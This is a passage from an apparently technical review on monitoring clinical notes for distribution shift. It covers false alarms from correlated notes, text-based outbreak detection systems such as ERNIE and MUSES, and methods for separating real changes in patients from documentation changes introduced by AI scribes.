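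Some alarms of this kind detect a real change that the hospital doesn't consider a fault. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a detector that raised an alarm on 29 of 45 batches without faults, which is a false alarm rate of 64% if only faults count. The detector had a fixed reference from one level of demand, and the batches covered three, so it had correctly found that current demand differed from its reference.

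### Repeat patients and copied text

Notes on the same patient resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of notes on different patients. If each patient has k notes in a batch, and the scores of two notes on the same patient have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the batch's average score is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if the notes were independent.

If a weekly batch has 200 notes, ten from each of 20 patients, and the scores of notes from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average score is 5.5 times what it would be if the notes were independent. The batch is then equivalent to only about 36 independent notes. A test of the average score that ignores this correlation and aims for a 5% false alarm rate will raise a false alarm in about 40% of weeks, or 21 times a year instead of two or three. Two-sample tests that shuffle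 individual notes between batches have the same problem. Shuffling whole patients, which keeps each patient's notes together, largely corrects it.

One patient's notes can mislead a betting monitor because it learns from recent notes. If a patient on dialysis stays for a month and has several notes a day, the monitor can learn that notes about dialysis have become more common and keep winning its bets as more arrive. It treats every note as separate evidence, even though they all concern the same patient. The same notes could mislead a conventional monitor with a fixed measure only if that measure happened to respond to dialysis.

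Copying text from one note to the next strengthens this dependence. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* cites an analysis of 1,670 hospital notes that found 78% redundancy among a patient's sign-out notes, which doctors write when they hand over care, and 54% among progress notes. Separating the notes by author would not solve the problem, because *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that 45.9% of duplicated text came from a note by someone else.

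Copied text can cause false alarms and delay correct ones. A detector may count one unusual paragraph pasted into 12 daily notes as 12 unusual notes. After a real change, clinicians may keep copying older paragraphs into new notes for days, which makes the new notes look more like the old ones.

A hospital can remove passages that already appear in the patient's earlier notes, or use only one note per patient in each period. In the weekly batch above, the second method would leave 20 of the 200 notes, so detection would take longer. Some links between notes would also remain, since patients on the same ward share doctors, templates and sometimes infections.

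Despite the guarantees, the hospital therefore still needs to test the monitor on its own records. Staff can run it over a past period with no known important change and count the alarms. The notes must stay in their original order, because shuffling removes the weekly cycles and the runs of notes on one patient that cause false alarms. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that on two non-clinical data streams, thresholds set on shuffled data produced false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs once the data were back in order. Zhou and colleagues drew their scribe streams at random, so their tests could not have revealed this problem.

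Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed nearly all of the changes introduced in the experiment. Dependence between observations explained only part of the problem, because the data were also drifting. If a hospital only raises its threshold until ordinary weeks trigger no alarms, the monitor may detect very little. The hospital should first account for known patterns by matching weekdays, grouping notes by patient and removing copied text, and then set the threshold.

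## Can alarms on clinical text reveal a new disease?

In disease surveillance, the alarm is meant to detect a change in the patients themselves. Health departments already count patients by syndrome, a predefined group of symptoms such as fever or vomiting, and investigate when a count rises above its usual level. This works well for influenza but less well for a disease nobody has described yet, because doctors will file its patients under several existing categories.

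Suppose ten patients in one week have a new infection that causes cough, headache and a metallic taste. Doctors record four of the cases as cough, three as headache and three as fatigue. If each category normally has about 100 patients a week, give or take ten, none of the counts looks unusual. If only one patient a month normally mentions a metallic taste, ten in a week would be unusual, but nobody would have had a reason to count that phrase.

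A single-text detector might flag these ten notes, but it would also flag misdirected letters, rare chronic illnesses and odd spelling. Cluster detection also requires the unusual notes to resemble each other, because notes that are unusual in the same way may have a common cause, while unrelated oddities are probably background. A cluster also gives investigators a list of patients to follow up, which a test for a change in the whole stream does not.

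### How ERNIE turns consultations into clusters

*AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* (Homburg, Danoe and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to notes by general practitioners (GPs), whom Dutch patients normally see before any specialist. Its system, ERNIE, used 446,354 consultations from the north of the Netherlands between 2015 and 2023.

1. The program selects consultations to which a GP gave at least one of 102 diagnosis codes related to infection, out of 1,257 codes in total.
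2. BERTje, a Dutch version of the language model BERT, turns the text into an embedding. The program adds the diagnosis code, the patient's age group and the month.
3. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, processes the result. It learned from earlier consultations, so it should rebuild familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The rebuilding error is the novelty score.
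4. ERNIE flags a consultation if its error is above the 90th percentile of the errors on the training data.
5. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups among the flagged consultations, based on their text and the patients' ages. Groups of fewer than five count as noise.
6. For each cluster, the program lists the words that are common in it and rare elsewhere, along with the patients' ages, sexes and postcodes.

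For each test, Homburg and colleagues trained ERNIE on all the consultations before the test period. The training data for the early 2020 test therefore included few or no COVID-19 consultations, while the data for the July 2022 test included more than two years of them.

The threshold is set to flag about 10% of ordinary consultations. The dataset averages around 4,100 consultations a month, so a typical month should produce roughly 400 flags. A single flag means very little, so ERNIE's usefulness depends on the clustering step.

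Only the clustering in ERNIE works without diagnostic codes, although the paper says that ERNIE does not rely on them. Codes determine which consultations enter the system and are also an input to the autoencoder. If GPs filed a new disease under codes outside the chosen 102, its notes would never reach the detector.

### Eight consultations before the first confirmed case

The Netherlands confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 27 February 2020. In the notes from January and February, ERNIE found 32 clusters. One contained eight consultations, and its keywords included "metallic flavour", "cough", "headache" and "infection". "Metallic flavour" was the most distinctive, and doctors later recognised changes in taste as a symptom of COVID-19. In March, ERNIE found a cluster of 498 consultations and another of nine with similar symptoms. The large cluster gave no early warning, since one of its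 keywords was "corona" and GPs evidently already had the disease in mind.

Probably no one would have picked out the eight consultations at the time. The other 31 clusters were mostly small and partly overlapping, and Homburg and colleagues suggest that growing concern about the pandemic may have changed who went to the doctor or what doctors wrote. A reader of the list in late February 2020 would not have known that a metallic taste mattered. ERNIE's numbers would not have helped much either. The eight notes were similar to each other, but their average error of 0.53 was the lowest that the paper's main text reports for any cluster, so ranking the clusters by error would have put them near the bottom. Homburg and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their examples knowing about the outbreaks.

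Nobody has shown that the eight patients had COVID-19. *No SARS-CoV-2 detection in the German CAPNETZ cohort of community acquired pneumonia* tested stored swabs from 195 patients in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and found no infection before the end of March 2020. The cohort was too small, and its patients too ill, to rule out eight mild cases in Dutch general practice. Elsewhere, *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* found the virus in a stored sample from 25 January 2020, and *Retrospective screening of routine respiratory samples revealed undetected community transmission* found it in three of 1,660 stored British samples, the earliest from 21 February. Early cases in the Netherlands are therefore plausible, but confirming these eight would have required samples from the patients.

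An earlier study by much of the same Dutch team shows that the text of a consultation is a poor substitute for a test. In *A Natural Language Processing Model for COVID-19 Detection*, Homburg, Meijer and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT classifier to recognise COVID-19 consultations. On the test set, 98% of its positive labels were correct. It too identified apparent cases weeks before the first confirmed one. The team then checked it on 8,987 consultations with patients who had taken a PCR test within a week. Only 22% of its positive labels were correct, little better than picking consultations at random, since 18% of them involved a positive test.

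The training data may explain much of this drop. All the negative examples came from before the pandemic and all the positive ones from during it, so the classifier could have learned to recognise notes written during the pandemic instead of notes about infected patients.

### Thirty invented cases of West Nile fever

Real outbreaks of new diseases are rare, so researchers often insert simulated cases into real records. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* did this with a modelled influenza epidemic and found that using the text of notes as well as diagnosis codes could reveal the epidemic sooner and reduce the number of cases in false alerts.

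To test ERNIE on a disease new to it, a GP on the research team wrote 30 consultations about patients with symptoms of West Nile virus. The team added them to the records for February 2020. ERNIE flagged 29 of the 30 and put 27 of them in a single cluster with six other consultations.

Several features of this test made detection easier than it would be in a real outbreak. One person wrote all the notes from the same case definitions, so the notes probably shared vocabulary and style. Real patients would see different GPs, some of whom might not ask about insect bites. The keywords included "mosquitoes", which is an unusual word in a Dutch consultation in February, and the autoencoder also received the month as an input. The test used thirty cases, six times the minimum for a cluster, so it does not show whether ERNIE could detect the first five or ten.

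In a harder simulation, several GPs would write the notes independently, and some notes would be brief or incomplete. The researchers could vary the number of cases and the season, then ask a public health doctor who doesn't know what they inserted to review all the clusters.

### How many clusters had a known event behind them?

Homburg and colleagues also tested ERNIE on July 2021, when the Netherlands had a summer surge of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which normally spreads in winter. They applied the version trained in the north to records from the east and south as well. As a control, they used July 2022 in the north, when the region had no reported outbreaks. The table shows the number of clusters from these tests and from early 2020, but excludes the simulation.

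| Period and region | Clusters | Fitted a known outbreak | No known event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2020, north | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| March 2020, north | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| July 2021, north | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| July 2021, east | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| July 2021, south | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| July 2022, north | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **46** | **11** | **35** |

About three-quarters of the clusters matched no known event. Some may have been small, unnoticed outbreaks, but the 11 that "fitted" an outbreak did so only in symptoms, timing and patients' ages, without laboratory confirmation.

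The RSV results are the best evidence for ERNIE. In all three regions it found respiratory clusters mainly among children under four, although it was trained only on northern records. But RSV was already a known disease, and one of the keywords in the east was "RS", which suggests some GPs had already thought of the virus. A simple count of respiratory codes in small children might have detected the surge just as well, and the study did not make that comparison.

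The alert burden is also uncertain. ERNIE produced nearly four clusters a week in early 2020 and none in July 2022. If false clusters occur at random, a month with none is compatible with a true rate of up to three a month, or 36 a year, at the 95% confidence level. The external tests covered only the RSV surge, so they don't show how often ERNIE would raise false alarms in another region during a quiet period.

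### Emergency visits in New York

Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, tested a system called MUSES on a much larger collection of shorter texts. The texts were the chief complaints from more than 28 million visits to the emergency departments of 53 New York City hospitals from 2010 to 2016. A chief complaint is a phrase, such as "headache and pain in rt arm", that a nurse records when the patient arrives.

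MUSES uses topic models, which represent a topic as a set of probabilities for words that tend to occur together. It first learns 25 topics from past complaints, such as one with "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea". It then learns 25 more from the latest three hours of complaints, making them as different as possible from the old ones. A group of patients whose complaints share an unfamiliar combination of words should end up in one of these new topics.

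The system then searches for a group with too many cases of a new topic. A group can be limited to one hospital, an age range, one sex and a period of one to three hours. If a group has C cases where past data predict B, its score is

F = C ln(C/B) + B − C when C is greater than B, and 0 otherwise.

An excess of seven cases scores 6.5 when two were expected but 0.3 when 83 were expected. MUSES compares the highest score with the highest scores from randomised data to allow for the number of groups it searches.

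ERNIE looked for patterns over a month or two, whereas MUSES looks for sudden local events. One cluster MUSES found was nine patients who had drunk tainted coffee. In the week after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, its clusters shifted from falls and shortness of breath to anxiety and depression, and then to patients seeking dialysis or methadone because their usual clinics had closed.

### What the health department thought of the clusters

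The city's health department rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from MUSES and the 500 highest-scoring from a method that compares the frequency of individual words. Nobles and colleagues mixed the two lists so that the raters did not know which method had produced each cluster.

The raters judged 320 of the MUSES clusters (64%) to be meaningful, compared with 246 (49%) for the word-based method. To find 100 meaningful clusters, staff would have had to look through 59 meaningless ones from MUSES or 125 from the word-based method. Common words and misspellings caused some of the false positives.

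The raters considered only 26 of the 200 highest-scoring MUSES clusters highly relevant to public health. Another 102 were real groups of similar patients that the department had no need to investigate, including 28 clusters of traffic accidents and eight of alcohol intoxication. The remaining 72 were meaningless.

The evaluation rated only the clusters that the methods found, so it can't show how many outbreaks both methods missed. Also, Nobles and colleagues learned the "past" topics from a sample of the whole period, including visits that came after the clusters. Using these later visits, which a live system would not have had, could have hidden some new events or prevented some false alarms about new wording.

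A second experiment avoided the problem by learning the initial topics from 2015 and testing on January to September 2016. Each day, staff labelled the five highest-scoring clusters as "to monitor", "to ignore" or "meaningless". Every two weeks, one version of MUSES added the labelled topics to its list of known ones, while the other version stayed the same. The updated version stopped searching for clusters of ignored topics but continued to search for monitored ones.

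| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant clusters | 32 | 49 |
| Types of relevant event | 18 | 24 |
| Clusters similar to ones that staff had chosen to ignore | 78 | 3 |

The feedback removed nearly all the repeats, but staff still had a lot to read. Five clusters a day over 38 weeks is about 1,330, and even with feedback only one in 27 was highly relevant. Filtering also risks hiding important clusters. Only the version without feedback found the clusters about dialysis and medication refills, which are ordinary requests but could signal a serious problem after a hurricane. There was only one cluster of each, so this may have been chance, but a health department should still review its list of ignored topics from time to time.

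Nobles and colleagues later ran MUSES on visits from March to June 2020, using January and February as the baseline. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters concerned COVID-19. But the first clear COVID-19 cluster appeared on 18 March, 17 days after the city's first confirmed case, and ten of the 29 clusters up to 5 April explicitly mentioned the virus or the disease. The run began on 1 March, so it could not have given a warning before then. The stored samples also show that some patients in the baseline months were already infected. MUSES detected a large epidemic, but this run provides no evidence that it would have discovered one early.

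### Vomiting dogs in the United Kingdom

Between December 2019 and March 2020, unusually many British dogs had acute vomiting, probably because of a canine coronavirus. Noble, Appleton and colleagues tested whether notes from veterinary practices would have revealed the outbreak (*Using topic modelling for unsupervised annotation of electronic health records*, 2021). They trained a 30-topic model on 200,000 notes from before the outbreak. One topic was about vomiting and diarrhoea, and its daily count had a correlation of 0.978 with the number of consultations that vets had labelled as gastroenteric.

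The model therefore reproduced a predefined category without using the vets' labels. That would be useful where nobody labels the notes, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find an unknown disease. In a simulation, Noble and colleagues took six kinds of complaint and added 100 notes a day of each for 60 days. They saw signals for stomach, respiratory and injury cases, but not for itching, tumours or kidney disease. Itching was already common and seasonal, and its notes were split between two topics.

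A rule that required two weeks of extreme counts would have raised an alarm in late December, two months before the peak. The researchers first heard anecdotal reports of the outbreak in January. But they call the rule arbitrary, present it as a retrospective example, and don't report how many false alarms it would have raised in other years.

### Has any system done this live?

All the detections described so far came from past records. Noble and colleagues say their system runs in near real time, but the results they report are retrospective. In *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, Martinez, Rozova and colleagues (2026) reviewed clinical language processing for infectious diseases. They searched mainly for work from 2022 onwards and found only three papers on emerging or unknown diseases, one of which was MUSES. Another described a system that looked for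 runs of days on which patients' symptoms did not fit any known disease. That system identified an outbreak of Enterovirus D68 in retrospect.

*ICARES* (Groeneveld, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the live use of a Dutch system that counts diagnosis codes. The system monitored respiratory infections, hepatitis and infections of the brain and its lining around Leiden and The Hague from October 2013 to October 2015. Staff checked a dashboard every day and investigated eight alerts, of which two were real clusters. One was a long influenza season. The other began as eight apparent cases of brain infection, but only three belonged to the same Enterovirus cluster. The six false alerts came from coding errors, double counting, unrelated cases and illnesses that were not acute or not infectious. The team dismissed two more alerts without a full analysis. They concluded that they had too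 few clusters to judge whether the system could slow the spread of an infection.

### What a prospective trial would need to record

A trial of a text-based system should fix the reference corpus, threshold and clustering rules in advance. It should also define what counts as an outbreak before anyone sees the results. After that, it would need to record:

- every alert, including those that staff dismiss, with the notes and keywords that they saw;
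- the time at which the notes reached the system and the time at which someone read the alert, since a cluster dated by the patients' visits can look earlier than it was;
- laboratory results for patients in the cluster and for similar patients outside it;
- the cause of each false alert, including changes in record-keeping that imitate an outbreak;
- outbreaks that other sources found and the system missed, with the date on which each source found them;
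- the hours that staff spent on alerts and any action they took.

The trial should also run a simple count of diagnosis codes on the same patients. If both methods detect an outbreak on the same day, using the text did not speed up detection, though its keywords may still help staff understand the cause.

A year of testing would give a much better estimate of the alert burden than a single month. If a system produced 12 false clusters in that time, the true rate would probably lie between about 6 and 21 a year. A year would probably still be too short to include a new disease, so most of the real events would be small outbreaks of known diseases. The researchers could add simulated cases at random times, written by GPs who had no part in building the system. Staff would have to agree to this beforehand without knowing the dates, and someone would have to reveal each simulation before staff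 contacted patients or issued a warning.

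## When the notes change, have the patients changed?

An alarm on a stream of notes may come from a new disease, but it may also come from a new template, a new billing rule or a storm that keeps people at home. A note depends on the patient's condition, on whether the patient reaches a doctor, and on what the doctor writes down. If u stands for a patient's condition, the share of notes with the text x is

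p(x) = Σ_u p(u) × p(seen | u) × p(x | u, seen) / p(seen).

A change in p(x) doesn't show which term on the right caused it.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, 200 of them have heart failure, and doctors mention it in the notes of half of those 200. Heart failure then appears in 10% of all notes. The table gives three hypothetical ways for that share to reach 14%.

| | Patients with heart failure | Share of them whose notes mention it | Share of all notes that mention it |
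|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 of 1,000 | 50% | 10% |
| More people have heart failure | 280 of 1,000 | 50% | 14% |
| 286 healthier patients stay away | 200 of 714 | 50% | 14% |
| Doctors record it more often | 200 of 1,000 | 70% | 14% |

If the extra mentions are worded like the old ones, no analysis of the text can separate these cases, but other records can. The number of notes falls by more than a quarter if healthier patients stay away, and prescriptions for heart drugs should rise if more people have heart failure.

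Clinical notes can change because the case mix changes, meaning the make-up of the patients by age, disease, severity and similar features. They can also change because of a documentation shift, which is a change in how staff record care, with no change in the patients.

### Three sources of change

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, March 2026) groups shifts by their source instead of their mathematical form.

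- Population-level shifts are changes in the patients, such as their ages, how common or severe their diseases are, and who gets a referral.
- Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts are changes in how institutions admit, treat and measure patients. For example, one clinic weighs its patients and another asks them what they weigh.
- Definition-level shifts are changes in what a medical term or code means. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so doctors recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

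Butler and colleagues say the categories can overlap. Severe weather, for instance, changes which patients turn up even though the same people are ill. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) report in *A global log for medical AI* that the share of patients who missed appointments at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York was about 5.5 percentage points higher during severe weather.

One of the framework's examples is the Will Rogers phenomenon, named after an American humorist who joked that migrants had raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. It occurs in cancer care when doctors use a more sensitive test and move some patients from one disease stage to another as a result. Suppose that four patients with early-stage cancer live another 10, 9, 8 and 4 years, and three with late-stage cancer live another 3, 2 and 1. Average survival is 7.75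 years in the early-stage group and 2 years in the late-stage group. A better scan then shows that the fourth early-stage patient's cancer has already spread, so doctors move that patient to the late-stage group. The averages rise to 9 and 2.5 years, although all seven patients live exactly as long as before.

More letters would also contain the term "late-stage", and those letters would, on average, describe milder illness than before. A monitor could correctly raise an alarm about either change even though nobody's health had changed.

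Butler and colleagues recommend drawing a causal graph, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects. For an AI scribe, a simple graph is

illness → visit → note ← scribe.

If this graph is right, introducing the scribe changes the notes but not the patients' ages or blood tests. A hospital can check whether those have stayed the same. The graph may be wrong, however. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often incomplete, and they consider simultaneous shifts more common than single ones in healthcare.

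### Records that moved without the patients

The best-documented cases come from structured data, meaning coded entries and measurements instead of free text. In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units. Its records form MIMIC-III, a widely used research database. The old system, CareVue, stored heart rate under item number 211, and the new one, MetaVision, used 220045. According to *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), the switch also left missing or incompatible entries in important tables.

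In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how the switch between record systems affected models that predicted deaths from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. With 181 raw measurements as inputs, one model's AUROC fell by 0.29 after the switch. When experts merged the measurements into 68 clinical categories, so that heart rate was the same feature under both systems, it fell by only 0.06. This suggests that most of the original fall came from the new item numbers. However, the experts also combined different ways of measuring the same thing, such as three kinds of glucose test, so the comparison isn't a perfect test. The remaining 0.06 could reflect changes in the patients, their care or the records.

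Nestor and colleagues tried grouping measurements automatically by matching their written descriptions to a medical dictionary. This helped some models but not others, and it worked less well than having someone who knew what the measurements meant group them by hand.

A second case comes from insurance claims, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, looked for outcomes that a model trained on the previous year's data predicted worse than a model trained on the current year's. Low kidney function was one of them. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and between 2017 and 2018 many of them switched from a formula called MDRD to one called CKD-EPI. A model trained on 2017 data could correctly predict that a patient would have a low result under the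 old formula, but the prediction counted as wrong because the laboratory recorded the result under the new formula's name.

The apparent change arose because one outcome was recorded under two names. When Ji and colleagues combined the results from both formulas into one outcome, its frequency stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% over the years, and the 2017 and 2018 models did equally well on 2018 data.

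A new formula can also change the result itself. For a woman of 55 with a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, the standard version of MDRD gives about 58 and the 2009 version of CKD-EPI gives about 63, before any adjustment for race. A value below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease, so her doctor might write "stage 3 kidney disease" one year and leave it out the next, even with the same creatinine level. A change that starts in structured data can therefore reach the notes.

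The third case involves lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Clalit Health Services in Israel used the latest LDH value as one of 48 inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in these values. Noori and colleagues report that staff traced the shift to a new test kit, which Clalit had introduced centrally in March.

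The LDH kit changed all at once, but the values drifted over 18 months because the model used each patient's latest result and patients had their next test at different times. If 10% of patients have a new test each month, the new kit accounts for 27% of the latest values after three months and 85% after 18. A gradual change is poor evidence that the patients are slowly changing. A sudden change doesn't prove a documentation shift, since an epidemic or the closure of a nearby hospital can change the patients within days.

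| Case | Kind of data | What changed | Best evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, 2008 | Structured | The record system | Merging old and new item numbers removed most of the effect |
| Kidney function, 2017–2018 | Structured | The formula | The combined outcome stayed about as common |
| LDH at Clalit, 2023 | Structured | The test kit | Staff traced the shift to the change of kit |
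| AI scribe at UCSF, 2026 | Text | The scribe software | The date of the vendor's update was known |

The last row is the monitoring experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the only one of the four cases that concerns text. Methods that worked on item numbers and laboratory values may be harder to apply to notes, because a hospital can merge two codes for heart rate in a table but has no such table for two ways of describing a breathless patient.

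### What an AI scribe changes

An AI scribe can change the wording, order, length and content of thousands of notes within weeks. Notes became longer at some hospitals and shorter at others. In one emergency department, they were 690 characters (roughly 115 words) shorter with a scribe. A novelty score that depends on text length would change because of this difference alone.

Content is harder to interpret than length. A doctor who types while talking may record only the reason for the visit, while a scribe may include every old illness the patient mentions. The scribe may also mention conditions the patient doesn't have. "No history of heart failure" and "her mother had heart failure" both contain the phrase "heart failure", so a simple count of the phrase can rise even when the number of recorded diagnoses doesn't.

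Extra diagnoses can also affect payment. Coding intensity is the number and seriousness of the diagnoses and services that a provider records for a given group of patients. If it rises after a hospital introduces a scribe, there are three main explanations, and each should show up differently in other records.

| Explanation | What other records should show |
|---|---|
| Doctors had recorded too little before | Older scans, blood tests or letters already point to the extra diagnoses |
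| Upcoding, or recording more than the facts support | Tests, treatment and the recorded conversation give little support for them |
| Doctors now deliver more services | The hospital carries out more examinations, tests or treatments |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same hospital. Scribe software may save a doctor enough time to examine patients more thoroughly, and may also suggest a billing code that the examination doesn't justify.

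The parties to this dispute also have money at stake. Many insurers pay more for visits that doctors record as complex, so hospitals benefit if the extra codes count as overdue corrections, and vendors can use the higher revenue to sell their scribes. Insurers paying those bills have a reason to call the same increase upcoding. But private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme receive more public money for members with more serious recorded diagnoses, so they may gain from the extra codes. A study by any of these parties can still be right, but readers should check how it separated the explanations.

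Payment rules can change records without any new software. Ji and colleagues found that the share of heart failure patients with an inpatient consultation in the following three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019, when Medicare stopped covering such consultations. Better health is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The drop alone doesn't show whether specialists saw these patients less often or billed the same visits under other codes.

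### Heart failure in 18% of scribe notes

Suppose that, at the hospital where mentions of heart failure rose from 10% to 14% of notes, half of the notes now come from a scribe. If heart failure appears in 18% of those notes and 10% of the rest, the average is 14%. The rate in the other notes hasn't changed, so the whole rise is in the scribe's notes. This is evidence that the scribe caused it.

Even if doctors with sicker patients adopted the scribe first, that alone can't explain the rise, because dividing the same patients between two groups of doctors doesn't change the overall rate. If it explained the 18% rate among doctors using the scribe, the rate among the other half would have had to fall to 2% to keep the average at 10%.

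Selection can still explain the figures if something else changed too, such as the hospital opening a heart failure clinic whose doctors all use the scribe. The rate in the other notes may also have risen to 10% from a lower level. To find out, the hospital needs to know how often the same two groups of doctors mentioned heart failure before it introduced the scribe. The table gives three possible histories, all with an overall rate of 10% before and 14% after.

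| Earlier rate, future scribe users | Earlier rate, other doctors | Change, scribe users | Change, other doctors | Estimated effect on scribe notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | +8 points | 0 | +8 points |
| 12% | 8% | +6 points | +2 points | +4 points |
| 14% | 6% | +4 points | +4 points | 0 |

The last column subtracts the change among other doctors from the change among scribe users, a method known as difference-in-differences. In the first history, the scribe accounts for all four points of the overall rise. In the second, it accounts for two of the four, because it wrote only half of the notes. In the third, it accounts for none, and the hospital should look for a cause that affects everyone, such as a real increase in heart failure.

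This calculation assumes that each group wrote half of the notes in both periods and that, without the scribe, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The new heart failure clinic would break the second assumption. A hospital that plans to introduce a scribe in stages can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing at random which doctors get it first.

Doctors may also use the scribe for some patients and not others. A doctor who turns it on only for long, complicated consultations will have more heart failure in the scribe notes even if the software adds nothing. It is safer to compare all notes by doctors who have access to the scribe with all notes by doctors who don't, whether or not the scribe was used for a particular visit.

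### Evidence that the scribe did not write

If more of the hospital's patients really have heart failure, the change should also appear in records that the scribe doesn't produce. Age is the simplest to check. Triage acuity, the urgency a nurse assigns on arrival, is useful in an emergency department because the nurse usually sets it before the doctor's note is written. Blood levels of natriuretic peptides, which rise when the heart is under strain, are more direct evidence of heart failure.

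A fall in insurance claims for an illness can make it look rarer than it is, and prescription records can help correct that impression. Ji and colleagues found that claims for common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure fell in 2020, while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, and hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, rose. They concluded that chronic illness had probably stayed about as common while patients made fewer routine visits.

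None of these measures is fully independent of the change a hospital wants to explain. Nurses can judge urgency differently, and Butler and colleagues point out that scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness, vary with the scorer. Laboratory values can shift with the test kit, as at Clalit, and the share of patients who are tested depends on the staff.

AI tools may also influence testing. Noori and colleagues studied a model that warns of circulatory failure in a Swiss intensive care unit. In the four hours after an alarm, the probability of a new test for lactate, a marker of poor circulation, was 74%, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times. Staff may have ordered tests because of the alarm, or they may have noticed on their own that the patient was getting worse. If a scribe similarly prompts doctors to order more heart tests, the number of abnormal results can rise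 even if the patients haven't changed. The share of abnormal results among patients who would have been tested anyway is a better guide, though a hospital can only estimate who those patients are.

### Reweighting to a fixed case mix

The hospital can also ask how often notes would mention heart failure if the case mix had stayed the same. Suppose that before the scribe, 30% of patients were over 65, and doctors mentioned heart failure in 24% of these patients' notes and 4% of younger patients' notes. The overall rate was then 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. In the scribe notes, 40% of patients are over 65, and the rates are 36% for older patients and 6% for younger ones, which gives the observed 18%.

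To restore the old age mix, the hospital gives each older patient's note a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and each younger patient's note a weight of 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17. The rate in the scribe notes becomes

0.3 × 36% + 0.7 × 6% = 15%.

On this calculation, age explains three of the eight percentage points between 10% and 18%. The other five could come from the scribe or from differences that age doesn't capture, such as more severe illness within each age group.

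The hospital should then repeat its statistical test on the weighted notes. With 1,000 notes in each half, the remaining difference between 15% and 10% is more than three times its standard error if every note is independent. But if 20 doctors wrote each half, with 50 notes apiece, and notes by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large. The difference is then only about twice its standard error, and could come from a few doctors who often write about heart failure.

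Reweighting can badly mislead when it uses a variable that the scribe itself has changed. Suppose the hospital reweights by the share of complex patients, defined as those with many diagnoses in their notes. Before the scribe, 20% of patients counted as complex, and notes mentioned heart failure for 30% of them and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. The scribe lists more old diagnoses, so 52% of the same patients now count as complex. If the rates within the two groups stay at 30% and 5%, the overall rate rises to 18%. Reweighting to the old 20% share brings it back to 10%, so the hospital would conclude that the whole increase came from sicker patients, although the patients are the same.

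Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the same error in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using data from a music streaming service. A model predicted which users would cancel their subscriptions, partly from how much they listened. In one scenario, the researchers increased the share of users who listened less, and these users really were more likely to cancel. In another, a simulated software fault set the recorded listening of half the users to zero, though their behaviour had not changed.

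They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using the new outcomes. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting (assumes that the users changed) | Optimal transport (assumes that the recording changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

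Each method worked when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when the assumption was wrong or both things had changed. A hospital that doesn't know the cause of a shift should not assume that reweighting is harmless.

### Testing the two causes separately

Leest and colleagues propose a counterfactual test, which recreates each change on older data whose outcomes are already known. If the pipeline now loses a patient's age in 60% of records, for example, the program deletes the age from 60% of the old records too and fills the gap in the same way as the live system. It then reweights the old records to match the new population, using only variables A that staff or software still record as before:

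weight = p_new(A) / p_old(A).

Finally, the program estimates how much each recording change matters by undoing it while keeping the new population and the other changes. On the streaming data with simulated missing values, estimates of the model's accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points with both steps, 4.9 with ordinary reweighting and 13.5 assuming no change.

These experiments used tables with faults that the researchers had introduced and could identify. When they left some of the faults unidentified, the errors grew. A scribe changes the data in a more complicated way than a missing age does, because no simple rule can turn an old note into the one the scribe would have written.

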